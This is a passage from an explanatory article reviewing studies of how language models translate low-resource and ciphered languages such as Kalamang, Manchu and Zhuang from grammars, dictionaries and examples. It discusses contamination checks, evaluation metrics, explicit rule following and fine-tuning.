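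Schneider and Anastasopoulos look back on the 16-language study and call the translations into English from languages such as Kalamang "almost usable". They accept that later work has cast doubt on whether models understand the grammars, but still think the approach is worth pursuing because so many languages have little other material.

### When the model already knows the language

GPT-4o got its best Quechua score, 0.66, with no added material. Everything Court and Elsner added lowered the score, and the translations of word parts, which helped the weaker models most, brought it down to 0.54. GPT-4o's training data evidently included a fair amount of Quechua.

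The drop looks much less serious in the human ratings. Court and Elsner rated 50 translations by hand, and GPT-4o scored 108 out of a possible 150 points without any of the materials and 109 with all of them. They also counted errors that a grammar should prevent, such as the wrong subject or tense. These fell from 17 to 13 when the model had the translations of word parts, and to 11 when it also had the grammar passages and example sentences. This is a small change in a small sample, but it suggests that the materials corrected some grammar even though the automatic score fell.

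### Does ignoring the explanations mean failing to learn?

Aycock and colleagues limit their conclusion to translation. They say they found no evidence that models can use grammatical explanations effectively to translate, but add that this doesn't mean models can't understand books. They also ran most of the experiment on one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they chose over the larger Pro version because it was much cheaper. Flash dates from 2024, and a model that reads long technical text better might get more out of the same book.

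Shaw and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's chrF score for translation into Kalamang was 44.7 with "grammar only", 56.7 with "parallel only" and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the parallel sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the newer model doesn't seem to have got much more out of the grammar. But Shaw and colleagues don't say whether the "grammar only" version kept the book's own example sentences, as it did for Kanuri, so even the 44.7 may depend a lot on those examples.

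On the humanitarian sentences, the whole grammar did slightly worse than the examples on chrF, and the two tied when an English speaker judged how well the meaning had survived. The researchers had reasonably expected explanations to help with unfamiliar subjects. If the examples are about village life and the test is about infectious diseases, a model with general rules should do better than one that can only imitate.

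Their explanation is that a grammar may be a poor tool for translating, whoever reads it. They point to their linguist, who had the whole grammar and did no better than GPT-4.1 did with only the examples. They even suggest that a perfectly rational reader would probably translate worse with the grammar than with sentences alone. That can't be quite right, since such a reader could skip the explanations. And the linguist never tried working from the examples alone, so we don't know whether the explanations helped or hindered him.

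Aycock and colleagues suspect that models learn differently from people, who tend to learn to solve problems better from explained examples than by working everything out for themselves. Gemini did at least as well from the bare examples. They suggest that this may be partly because prompts full of sentence pairs look more like the material that developers use to train models to follow instructions. If so, different training might change this result.

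A model that learns a language from the example sentences and ignores the grammar explanations has still learned it. Gemini couldn't translate Kalamang without the examples and could translate some of it with them, which is in-context learning. If it inferred from a few dozen sentences that objects end in *=at*, and then put the ending on a noun it had never seen there, it worked out a rule without an explanation, which would be acquisition and arguably a more impressive kind than following instructions.

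These scores don't show whether the model applied a rule. It could instead find a close match among the examples, swap in a word or two and copy the rest, including the ending. The strong effect of vocabulary, and the success of five matching sentences per word, suggest that much of the improvement comes from this kind of copying, which is closer to combination. Telling the two apart would require sentences that a model can get right only by applying a rule. An average over 100 short sentences mixes those with many that it can get mostly right by looking up the words.

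## How can we know the language is new to the model?

All of these comparisons depend on the model having learned its Kalamang from the context and not in training. Nobody outside the AI companies can check that directly. Visser's grammar has been free to read online since 2022, and MTOB came out in 2023, so any model trained since then may already have been trained on the book that researchers put in its context. NLP News described Kalamang in early 2024 as "essentially absent" from training data, but also said that most models have probably seen some text in most of the languages on the web. Even a developer who searched its own data might miss some Kalamang text, because software often fails to recognise rare languages.

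Loanwords such as *fiber* also let a model understand a little Kalamang without having learned the language. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) point out in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* that even languages missing from the web are likely to share some visible features with better-known ones.

### Catching a model that has seen the test

One way to detect a leak is to compare a model's performance on old and new test sentences. Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The old sentences came from FLORES-200, a public collection of human translations between English and about 200 languages. The new ones came from BBC News articles that were available in both English and one of 36 other languages and were published after Claude's training data ended. Since news might be harder to translate, they compared Claude's performance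 on each set with that of Google Translate and Meta's NLLB.

For translation into English, Claude beat both Google Translate and NLLB for 58 percent of the languages on FLORES-200, but for only 25 percent on the BBC news articles. Google Translate and NLLB performed about the same relative to each other on both sets. Enis and Hopkins concluded that Claude had probably seen FLORES-200 in training, and that this had inflated its results by 1 or 2 percentage points.

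That is far smaller than the 32 to 46 points that models gained on Kalamang when given half the book and the sentence pairs. But Claude had already learned most of the FLORES-200 languages from other text, so having seen the test added little. With Kalamang, a leaked grammar or test set might be the source of nearly everything the model had learned about the language.

Using new text can also cause problems. Google Translate did suspiciously well on the BBC articles when translating from English. Enis and Hopkins suspect that BBC journalists use it for their first drafts, which would make the reference translations resemble Google's. Kalamang has no news service to provide new text. Researchers could ask speakers for new sentences, which would rule out memorised answers, but the model might still remember the grammar.

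### What a low score without the book proves

The usual evidence that Kalamang is new to a model is that the model translates it badly without help. In MiniMax's tests, five models given no material scored between 6.0 and 20.2 chrF when translating into Kalamang. Even the 20.2 doesn't show that a model knew some Kalamang, because unrelated text sometimes scores higher than that.

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on passages in languages disguised by swapping letters. Given only the passages, the model produced English translations that were unrelated to the originals but still averaged about 26 chrF. These passages were longer than MTOB's sentences, and longer texts share more letter sequences by chance, so 26 isn't the right baseline for Kalamang. Still, the result suggests that a score in the teens is weak evidence that a model can translate the language.

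A low score without the book shows that the model has not memorised the test translations or learned Kalamang well. The score can't rule out faint knowledge that helps only when combined with something else, such as the book. Someone who studied Latin for two years at school may be unable to translate a line of Virgil without help, but will do much better with a dictionary than someone who never took Latin.

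Manchu seems to be a language that models partly know despite scoring poorly on it. Without help, GPT-4o scored 3.4 on BLEU, an older measure that counts matching words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. Bafna and colleagues treat any score under 5 as trivial. But Pei and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o, and every other model they tested, knew some Manchu.

In Aycock and colleagues' tests on Kalamang, scores rose steadily with the share of the test words that appeared in the prompt. A model that remembered many Kalamang words should have depended less on being shown them. It is therefore unlikely that Gemini 1.5 Flash, at least, already knew many Kalamang words, but this result is only weak evidence about later models.

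### Disguising a language

Researchers can use a ciphered language to rule out the possibility that the model saw the language in training. They take a language with plenty of written material, swap its letters according to a fixed scheme, and present the result to the model as a new language. The resulting words didn't exist before, so the model can't have seen them.

Bafna and colleagues did this with Spanish, among others. A program shuffled the vowels among themselves and the consonants among themselves, so that the new words would still look pronounceable. In their shuffle, *e* becomes *o*, *s* becomes *k*, *t* becomes *j* and *a* becomes *í*, which turns *esta* ("this") into *okjí*. Here is a whole sentence, meaning "This is an example sentence":

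| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | esta | es | una | frase | de | ejemplo |
| Ciphered | okjí | ok | áfí | plíko | yo | osoñztó |
| Word for word | this | is | a | sentence | of | example |

The program then makes the same swap in everything else the model will see, including the word list and the example translations, but leaves the English unchanged. The entry for *hermano*, "brother", becomes *golñífó*. The plural *hermanos* would be *golñífók*. Because every *s* has become a *k*, other nouns that form their plural with *-s* in Spanish now form it with *-k*. A careful reader could work out this rule from examples, as with a real language.

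Bafna and colleagues called this language Serra and told GPT-5.1 that it was a newly discovered Romance language. They also supplied a list of the names in each text, because people can usually spot names even in a language they don't know. When the model translates into Serra, a program reverses the swap so that the researchers can judge the result as ordinary Spanish. This makes Serra much more practical to test than Kalamang, for which hardly anyone can judge a translation.

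### Manchu with its letters moved along

Pei and colleagues used a cipher to find out how much Manchu their models already knew. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that the Manchu word *amban* became *encep*. Then they compared translations from ordinary and enciphered Manchu. In both cases the model had a dictionary and ten similar sentences.

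All six models tended to do worse on the enciphered text, which suggests that they all had some prior knowledge of Manchu. The drop was small for five of them and clearly larger for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Pei and colleagues think DeepSeek-V3 saw more Manchu because its developer trained it on a lot of Chinese text. If so, that earlier exposure may explain part of its lead over GPT-4o on ordinary Manchu (37.9 chrF to 33.7).

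They conclude that the models rely mainly on the context. The results for Meta's Llama 3 models, which they tested in four sizes, support this. The larger versions did better on both ordinary and enciphered Manchu, and a better memory for Manchu words couldn't have helped with words like *encep*.

The drop may overstate or understate the model's prior knowledge of Manchu. The cipher also scrambled any names and Chinese loanwords in the text, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with knowing Manchu. But a model that decoded the cipher could still have used what it already knew of the language, and the drop would then understate that knowledge. Marmonier and colleagues cite earlier research in which advanced models could read text in simple ciphers such as the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and is very similar to the Manchu cipher.

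I doubt that this happened much with Manchu, since the models could barely translate it even undisguised. The risk is more serious with a language such as French, which they know extremely well. Marmonier and colleagues therefore replaced some letters with pairs of letters, so that *cheval*, "horse", might become *jeugzorc*, and used a different scheme for each of their 1,400 basic test items.

Researchers could encipher Kalamang in the same way. With the Manchu scheme, *Bal se sorat koraru* ("The dog has bitten the fish") would become *Cem ti tusev lusesa*, and the difference between the model's scores on the two versions would roughly indicate how much it had remembered. The grammar book would be harder to encipher because it mixes Kalamang and English in the same paragraphs. Pei and colleagues left the grammar passages out of their cipher test for this reason.

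### Could GPT-5.1 undo the cipher?

A Caesar cipher on the English alphabet has only 25 possible shifts. Shuffling the 5 vowels and 21 consonants separately gives 5! × 21! possible schemes, about 6 billion trillion. People break such ciphers by counting how often each letter occurs, but that takes a fair amount of text.

Bafna and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 could undo the disguise. They gave it 150 passages in disguised Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, and told it to guess the underlying language, work out the cipher, recover the original text and translate it. It consistently guessed English for French, Turkish and Telugu, and mostly for Hindi. It often identified Polish correctly, presumably because letters such as *ł* and *ę* still appear after the shuffle. Its reconstructions scored under 5 BLEU against the original text in every language, including Polish.

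When GPT-5.1 tried to break the cipher, its English translations averaged 36 chrF, compared with 42 when it had the usual materials and simply translated, and 61 with the undisguised languages. Trying to break the cipher evidently made the translations worse, which is good evidence that GPT-5.1 wasn't breaking it in the main experiment.

This evidence covers one model and a few short prompts. Bafna and colleagues accept that a model with the right training and enough text might succeed, so researchers would need to repeat the check with each stronger model.

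### Ten new languages, one kind of help at a time

The main experiment used ten disguised languages: the five above plus German, Spanish, Marathi, Vietnamese and Czech. GPT-5.1 translated 100 passages in each direction for every language. Bafna and colleagues added the materials one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and read samples in four of the languages to see what had changed.

| Material added | What it contained | What improved |
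|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | Entries for the words in the passage and for similar-looking words | The model had something to work from |
| Examples | Three translated passages similar to the one in question | It stayed closer to the topic and picked up some phrases |
| Dictionary forms | Entries for the basic form of each word, such as "go" for "went" | It found more of the words |
| Grammatical labels | Part of speech, tense, number and so on for each word | It sometimes chose the right meaning of an ambiguous word |
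| Summary of the grammar | Basic word order and a few general features | It put simple phrases in a better order |

The benefits were uneven, and those from the grammatical information faded as passages got longer.

Translation into English improved as materials were added. On the averages above, the full set raised chrF from about 26 to 42, just under halfway to the 61 that GPT-5.1 reached with the undisguised languages. Translation from English was barely better than the output of a program that replaced each English word with its first dictionary equivalent, at least on the two metrics designed to assess meaning and quality.

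The 16-language study found a similar split between reading a language and writing it. Here, the prompts also contained very little of the information needed to write Serra. For translation into Serra, the grammatical labels described the *English* words, and GPT-5.1 hardly needed that help. The three example passages and the list of mostly basic forms didn't show how to conjugate a verb. The poor results in this direction are therefore partly due to insufficient material, and are weaker evidence of what the model could learn from a full grammar with a thousand examples.

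Bafna and colleagues tried adding verb tables for five of the languages. The model got more verbs right, but inconsistently, and its overall scores didn't rise.

### Why the scores disagree

Nearly all of these translations failed by one measure, GEMBA-MQM, which uses a language model to list the errors in a translation. A minor error adds 5 penalty points, a major one 10 and a critical one 25, and the total is capped at 25. With all the materials in the table, only 11.9 percent of the translations into English and 1 percent of those from English scored better than 25.

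Although chrF rose by 16 points, about 88 percent of the translations still got the lowest mark, 25, because a single critical error is enough for that mark. A translation with one such error scores the same as complete nonsense, so the measure misses much of the model's partial progress. In one German example, someone says that a device came back online for half a minute about an hour ago. With help, GPT-5.1 wrote that it "came back on roughly an hour ago" and had now been online for about half a minute. This error could matter, but the model had clearly understood a good deal.

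chrF has the opposite fault, as the misplaced Kalamang verb showed, and is too kind to the right words in a bad sentence. The word-replacing program turned "But let's rewind a bit" into *mais laisser rembobinage un bit*, which is something like "but to let rewinding a bit", where the last word is the kind of bit found in a computer.

The third metric, xCOMET, is a neural network trained to judge translations by their meaning. Across individual translations into English, its scores correlated only weakly with chrF (0.25). For translations from English, the correlation was −0.28, so translations with more matching letters tended to score slightly worse for meaning.

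Since the Kalamang results depend heavily on chrF and chrF++, we don't know how many of the models' Kalamang sentences a speaker would find usable. Bafna and colleagues, who could read several of the languages in their study, judged the translations in both directions too poor for practical use.

### More words, or a closer starting point

The materials often failed because the dictionary lacked a word or the right form of it. To see how much this mattered, Bafna and colleagues translated each word separately with Google Translate and used the results as a nearly complete dictionary. Translation into English generally improved, and German gained more than 10 xCOMET points. This fits the Kalamang evidence that much of the benefit comes from vocabulary. The test also supplies a little grammar, though, because Google Translate often translates a plural as a plural. Translations into the disguised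 languages remained poor.

Translation from English into the disguised language worked better by way of a related language. For disguised Marathi, for example, the researchers first translated the English into ordinary Hindi, then gave GPT-5.1 the Hindi text with Hindi word meanings and examples. The automatic scores rose only slightly. But when people compared 50 pairs of translations in each of three languages, they judged the word order more natural in the versions that went through a related language every time. Hindi and Marathi benefited most, because their word order is so different from that of English. Idioms were also translated better, since a literal translation between related languages is more likely to make sense.

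In this case, the model received a sentence already arranged in nearly the right way. It therefore had less to learn, and had not necessarily learned more of the new language.

A test on multiple-choice questions in the disguised languages had a similar result. GPT-5.1 did better when it translated each question into English before answering than when it answered directly, even though it had the same materials both times. It could use what it had learned from the context to translate, but had more trouble using it while also working out the answer.

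### New words with familiar grammar

Ciphering a language changes its vocabulary but keeps its grammar. Serra has the word order, articles and genders of Spanish, and GPT-5.1 was trained on a vast amount of Spanish. The model can benefit from that training without breaking the cipher, an advantage that a learner of Kalamang doesn't have. The prompt describes Serra as a Romance language, which suggests from the start that adjectives will usually follow their nouns and that verbs will change with the subject.

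Good results on a ciphered language are mostly evidence that a model can learn new words and attach them to patterns it already knows, which is closer to combining existing skills than to acquiring a new one. Poor results are harder to dismiss, because the model did badly even though it already knew those patterns.

In other respects, a cipher can make a language harder than a real one. It removes the borrowed words and similarities to known languages that help people with most foreign languages. It also destroys some regular sound patterns. In Turkish, for instance, the vowels in an ending normally match those in the word it attaches to, and shuffling the vowels breaks this pattern. Bafna and colleagues present their method as a supplement to work on real languages, and note that it can't imitate a language whose grammar is unlike that of any widely spoken one.

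To test a model on new grammar, researchers have to change the rules as well as the letters. Marmonier and colleagues made a start on this with a version of French in which endings become prefixes and the word order is reversed.

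## Can models apply grammar rules without example translations?

Grammar books almost always illustrate their rules with translated examples, so a correct translation doesn't show whether the model followed the explanation or copied an example. Aycock and colleagues removed the examples from the Kalamang book, but they didn't choose their test sentences to depend on particular rules. A better test uses sentences that the model will mistranslate unless it applies a particular rule. It also supplies the vocabulary, so that the model can't do better just by picking up words from the explanations.

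### A rule that a few examples can't replace

Marmonier and colleagues built a test like this from French and Latin, using their letter-pair cipher. The cipher hides the words but keeps the endings regular. A modern cipher would disguise the same ending differently each time, leaving no grammar to learn. They adapted a short grammar for each language from Wikipedia.

One exercise is to translate "the confessions" (*les aveux* in French) into a language called Biruméolébu. The dictionary gives *dusémép* for "confession". According to the grammar, most nouns form their plural with *-v*, but nouns ending in *-dup* or *-mép* take *-ri*, with four listed exceptions. *Dusémép* isn't one of the four, so its plural is *dusémépri*. The article before any plural noun is *nmév*, so the answer is *nmév dusémépri*.

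The grammar also includes a few translated examples, such as *fmépri*, "games", and *xomépv*, "tires". Without their plural endings, both nouns end in *-mép*, so someone who saw only these examples couldn't tell which ending to give *dusémép*. They could tell from the explanation, which lists the word for "tire" as an exception.

The model received the necessary dictionary entries by themselves, with the grammar's translated examples, or with full grammar excerpts containing both explanations and examples. Any improvement from the full excerpts over the translated examples must come from the explanations and the tables of endings. Of the 158 nouns in the French dictionary, 121 appear nowhere in the grammar, so the model couldn't copy their plurals from it.

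Marmonier and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in December 2024. They gave full marks only to translations that matched the expected answer exactly, though they accepted any word order for Latin. A translation with an adjective on the wrong side of its noun got half marks. The table gives the percentage correct when the model translated from English and reasoned in writing before it answered. The last column shows results for the same model after extra training.

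| Type of phrase | Example | Dictionary only | With examples | With full grammar | Full grammar, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | the corals | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Masculine noun and adjective | the new games | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Feminine noun and adjective | the pretty houses | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb | we would choose | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb and plural noun | she was admiring the corals | 0 | 0 | 8 | 91 |
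| Noun with a clause | the crosses that we chose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin sentence | the horse fears the pirate | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made a large difference for plural nouns, but the untrained model's success fell quickly as the grammar got harder. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular, so for "the pretty houses" the model had to make the adjective feminine before making it plural. This extra step lowered its score from 31 percent to 3 percent.

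Translation into English was easier, and the explanations helped there too. The model translated 100 percent of plural nouns correctly with the full grammar and 68 percent with the examples. Across all 14 phrase types in the test, it averaged 32.4 percent with the full grammar, 22.8 percent with the examples and 2.4 percent with the dictionary alone.

The comparison puts examples at some disadvantage because it included so few. With a dozen more nouns in *-mép*, the model might have worked out the usual ending itself, and the Kalamang book has more than a thousand example sentences. So the experiment shows that a model can use explanations, but not that explanations are better than a large set of examples.

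### What training on worked answers adds

Marmonier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 5,100 exercises in languages based on French. Most spelled out the reasoning: find the noun, work out its plural, choose the article, and put them together. Every exercise used a new cipher, and the training grammars were worded differently from the test grammars.

The average score for translation from English rose from 9.5 to 62.9 percent with the full grammar, but stayed at 1.4 percent with only the dictionary and the examples. So the model had become much better at following explanations, at least of French grammar, and hadn't learned to decode the cipher.

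The model got no better at Latin, which was not in its training. When it was given the full grammar, its score for translating Latin sentences into English fell from about 13 percent to 1.5 percent. Training on simple French didn't carry over to difficult French either. After training on nouns and adjectives alone, the model scored 98 percent on plural nouns but still scored zero on phrases like "the crosses that we chose".

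Training also taught the model a shortcut. When it answered without reasoning first, the trained model correctly translated 81 percent of the plural nouns into English using only the dictionary, up from zero. It had no grammar to consult, so it had probably learned that the answer in these exercises is nearly always plural. This shortcut couldn't help with translation from English, where the model had to produce the right ending.

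### A grammar for two languages at once

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, removed the example translations altogether. They replaced the grammar book with a synchronous context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence in two languages at the same time. Each rule takes a symbol, such as VP for "verb phrase", and says what to replace it with in each language. Here is a tiny one for English and Japanese:

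| Symbol | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| S (sentence) | NP VP | NP VP |
| VP (verb phrase) | VB NP | NP VB |
| NP (noun phrase) | I | watashi wa |
| NP (noun phrase) | the box | hako wo |
| VB (verb) | open | akemasu |

You start with S and replace one symbol at a time, always using the same rule on both sides:

| Symbol replaced | English so far | Japanese so far |
|---|---|---|
| S | NP VP | NP VP |
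| VP | NP VB NP | NP NP VB |
| NP (subject) | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
| VB | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
| NP (object) | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

Only the VP rule changes the word order, putting the verb before the object in English and after it in Japanese. "Context-free" means that a rule can apply to its symbol regardless of the symbols around it, so this grammar would also produce "the box open I". To translate an English sentence, you work out which rules would have built it, then apply the Japanese side of the same rules.

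Both languages in the experiment were invented. One test sentence was *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. The grammar lists *sirlob* and *livhuj* as names, translated as *zatpuj* and *vacfaq*, and *rofxew* as a verb, translated as *tuvrol*. The other language puts the object first and the subject last, so the translation is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*.

A program generated both sentences, so Petty and colleagues could check for an exact match instead of relying on an overlap score. The task is easier than real translation in some ways, because each word has a definite counterpart and there is very little ambiguity. They therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well models handle one part of translation, carrying out clearly stated rules.

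### Thousands of rules, or thousands of words?

The grammars ranged from 25 rules to nearly 10,000, and the sentences from 3 words to 50. Petty and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Gemma 3, a family of smaller models from Google. This table comes from their test of grammar size, in which the verb moved from the middle of the sentence to the end:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact match | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ |
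|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% | 99.7 |
| 117 | 97.9% | 99.8 | 94.6% | 99.4 |
| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% | 94.0 |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% | 65.3 |
| 6,037 | 68.8% | 95.2 | 2.9% | 49.5 |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% | 44.3 |

Sentence length mattered less. On average across all grammar sizes, GPT-5 translated 95.0 percent of the shortest sentences correctly and 73.4 percent of the longest. The Gemma models got no sentence exactly right in this test.

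A chrF++ score in the forties doesn't guarantee many correct sentences, which is a reason for caution about the Kalamang scores. With the largest grammar, GPT-5-mini scored 44.3 but got only about one sentence in 75 right. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 43.7 for translation into Kalamang with all its materials. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, and a Kalamang sentence can have several good translations.

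Petty and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of many rules and applying them over a long sentence. However, most of their rules are dictionary entries. In the 57-rule grammar they print in full, 26 rules describe how to build phrases and 31 pair up words. Every grammar size in the table is 37 more than a round number, which suggests that the larger grammars kept the same phrase rules and only added words. If so, the 8,037-rule grammar has only about two dozen phrase rules, and the rest are dictionary entries.

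GPT-5's mistakes fit this reading. Its most common mistake was choosing the wrong word in the right language, like translating "cat" into French as *chien* ("dog"). It also left some words untranslated and omitted others. With the largest grammar, 48.7 percent of its translations were correct, and another 7.1 percent had the right words in the wrong order. The other 44 percent had at least one wrong or missing word.

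That makes the fall in accuracy less discouraging for grammar, since ordinary software can look up words in a list of any length. The fall also suggests how GPT-5 might perform on Kalamang, whose word list has 3,813 entries, close in size to the 4,037-rule grammar on which it got 75 percent.

The percentages aren't very stable across tests. GPT-5 had scored 48.7 percent, but it scored only 21.2 percent in a separate test of word order that used the same pair of orders and a grammar of almost the same size. It's safer to compare figures within a test than across tests.

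### Word order, verb endings and scripts

In the word-order test, the source language always used the English order of subject, verb, object. The target language used the same order, put the verb last, or put the object first and the subject last. Fewer than 1 percent of the world's languages normally use this third order. With about 4,000 rules, GPT-5 got 47.1, 52.9 and 45.8 percent right on the three orders, respectively. It followed the rare order about as well as the English one, so it wasn't just using the order it had seen most in training.

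GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, did much worse when the word order changed. With a grammar of only 46 rules, it got 89.2 percent right when the order stayed the same, 12.1 percent when the verb moved to the end and 8.3 percent when the order was reversed. In both of the harder cases, it produced the right set of words about 80 percent of the time, but usually in the wrong order. The finding that word order hardly matters therefore holds for GPT-5 but not for every model.

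Accuracy seemed to depend heavily on verb agreement, where a verb's form changes with its subject, as in "she walks" and "they walk". With 25 rules, GPT-5 got 99.6 percent of translations right when neither language had agreement, and between 40 and 45 percent when one or both did. With 10,000 rules, accuracy was lowest, at 24.6 percent, for translation from a language without agreement into one with it.

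But when only one of the two languages had agreement, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini got exactly the same scores at each of the four smallest grammar sizes, even though GPT-5 did far better in the size test. This suggests that something in the test sentences, perhaps more than one defensible answer, lowered both models' scores. Agreement may well be hard for models, but probably less hard than these scores suggest.

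Accuracy also fell with unfamiliar scripts. With about 4,000 rules, GPT-5 got 54.6 percent right when the target language used the Latin alphabet, 43.8 percent with Cyrillic and 37.5 percent with Hebrew letters. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it got nothing right, even with only 46 rules. With that many rules and no vowel marks, it got 99.6 percent right. Petty and colleagues think models tend to produce sequences of characters that were common in training. Some of the errors support this, such as a letter from an Indian script in the middle of a Cyrillic word. However, a computer can store vowel-marked Hebrew in several ways that look identical. Unless the scoring program treated these versions as the same, it may have rejected some correct answers.

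### Finding one rule among 109

Zhang and colleagues returned to a real language, Zhuang. More than 16 million people in southern China speak it, but language models have learned very little of it. The researchers took 109 rules from two textbooks, along with 608 phrases and sentences that each require a particular rule. For example, adjectives follow nouns in Zhuang, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". They always gave the model a list of the words it needed.

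These are the chrF++ scores for Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest of the three models they tested:

| Given besides the words | Zhuang into Chinese | Chinese into Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3 | 49.1 |
| A random rule | 29.0 | 49.3 |
| All 109 rules | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| The right rule | 50.5 | 78.7 |
| Two examples of the right rule | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| The right rule and two examples | 68.0 | 91.0 |

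The right rule raised the scores by 22 and 30 points without any example translations. A random rule had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the rule's content. Two well-chosen examples helped even more than the rule, as Aycock and colleagues would have predicted. But adding the rule to the examples raised the scores by another 7 to 11 points, so the rule must have supplied something that the examples didn't.

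When the model received all 109 rules at once, it kept only about half to two thirds of this benefit. The whole list is about 4,400 tokens, less than a twentieth of the length of the Kalamang book that Aycock and colleagues used, but the model already had trouble finding the relevant rules.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by asking models to pick out the rules that a sentence needed. Given the full list, Qwen-2.5-72B included the right rule about half the time, and a version with a tenth as many weights almost never did. When the models were instead shown one rule at a time and asked whether it applied, the large model identified the right rule 89 percent of the time for translation into Chinese and 85 percent for translation into Zhuang. The small model did so 55 and 68 percent of the time. Both models also accepted some rules that the sentence didn't need, but they kept no more than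 about four of the 109 rules on average.

### Rules rewritten as code

A grammar rule is often a short procedure in disguise. In Zhuang, the verb *dwg*, "to be", usually drops out of a simple statement, but a negative sentence must keep it and put *mbouj*, "not", in front. As a program, the rule is roughly:

```
if the sentence is negative:
    subject + mbouj + dwg + the rest
otherwise:
    subject + the rest
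```

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite all 109 rules as code like this, each with a list of steps at the top. The translating model reads the code in place of the prose, and the code is never run.

Writing the rules as code helped models both find and apply them. When models checked the rules one at a time for translation into Chinese, Llama-3.1-70B found 82 percent of the right ones in code and 70 percent in prose, though Qwen-2.5-72B barely improved. Once Qwen had the right rule, code raised its score from 50.5 to 61.1 for translation into Chinese and from 78.7 to 86.7 for translation into Zhuang. The gain into Chinese was largest for the hardest rules, which involve about two operations each, such as adding a word and then moving another. Scores on those rose from 34.6 to 48.6.

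Setting out the steps in order probably makes the model less likely to skip one. But some of the improvement may be due to GPT-4o, which had to interpret each rule to rewrite it and so did part of the translating model's work in advance.

When the rules were written as code and checked one at a time, Qwen scored 55.7 into Chinese and 74.3 into Zhuang, up from 42.6 and 64.2 when it was given the whole list in prose. This takes 109 checks per sentence, and the code is about seven times as long as the prose. That may be practical for a short textbook, but a full reference grammar would need many more checks.

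Real sentences usually need several rules. On 96 sentences that needed two, Qwen's score for translating into Chinese was 25.2 when it was given no rules, 31.6 with one and 41.7 with both. When a model merged the two rules into a single piece of code, the score rose to 52.7.

The method helped less with Kalamang. Zhang and colleagues took 152 example sentences from Visser's grammar and gave Qwen the paragraph before each one. This raised the score from 34.6 to 39.2 for translation into English and from 63.8 to 67.3 for translation into Kalamang. Code added another 1.5 points into English and nothing into Kalamang. Visser's paragraphs build on earlier ones, so a single paragraph can be hard to follow alone. Some also discuss the sentence the model had to translate, which would have made the test easier.

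### Do models ignore explanations, then?

In these experiments, GPT-5 almost always translated correctly when it had a small grammar and no translated sentences to copy. This is evidence that models can use grammatical explanations effectively to translate. Aycock and colleagues had found no such evidence.

The earlier result could still hold for the Kalamang book, because none of these studies gave a model a complete reference grammar without its examples. They used short rules from Wikipedia and textbooks, or a formal notation, and nearly always supplied the vocabulary. A reference grammar spreads the same kind of information over hundreds of pages of technical prose, with qualifications and cross-references. A model that can follow a rule when given one may still get very little from 80,000 tokens of such prose.

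Trouble finding the right passage can't fully explain the difference, though, because even well-matched grammar passages hardly helped with Manchu. The choice of test sentences may account for much of it. Zhang and colleagues chose sentences that depend on a rule. Explanations could be essential for translating those sentences but hardly raise the average score on ordinary text. Kalamang sentences chosen in the same way would be a better test of what models get from Visser's prose.

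The main limits on models, then, are how much they have to search and how many steps they have to carry out. Searching is the easier problem, since a program can look up words and a model can check rules one at a time. The number of steps may be a more basic limit, but newer models seem able to handle more of them. In late 2024, GPT-4o-mini could rarely make an adjective both feminine and plural. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got most sentences of more than 30 words exactly right, though it is a much larger model and had an easier kind of grammar to follow.

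## Can further training make models better at learning a language?

Fine-tuning taught GPT-4o-mini to follow French grammar rules in any cipher, but did not make it better at Latin. So it is still unclear whether a model can get better at learning languages in general, the way a linguist who has worked on ten languages finds the eleventh easier.

Training can also teach a model one language's material so that it can translate without the book. This is easy to confuse with training a model to use grammar books, because both can raise a Kalamang score. But a model trained to use grammar books still needs the book to translate, and learning the Kalamang book doesn't make a model any better prepared for Manchu.

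### Rewarding a model for good translations

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to train the general skill. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 11 languages each. Four were varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. The other seven, which included Gyeli, Japhug and Ulwa, had published grammars. The researchers left Kalamang out of the training so that they could use it for the test.

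Each prompt contained, in order, a short description of the language, the sentence to translate, two dictionary entries for each word, three or five translated sentences and, where a grammar was available, two passages from it. It ended with an instruction to reason step by step before translating. A program chose the entries, sentences and passages by looking for the longest sequence of letters that two texts share in the same order. A search for *sorat* can therefore find the dictionary entry *sor* despite the added ending, because the two words share three letters. Most of the languages had no adequate dictionary, so GPT-5 mini wrote one for each from the grammar and its examples. No speaker checked the entries.

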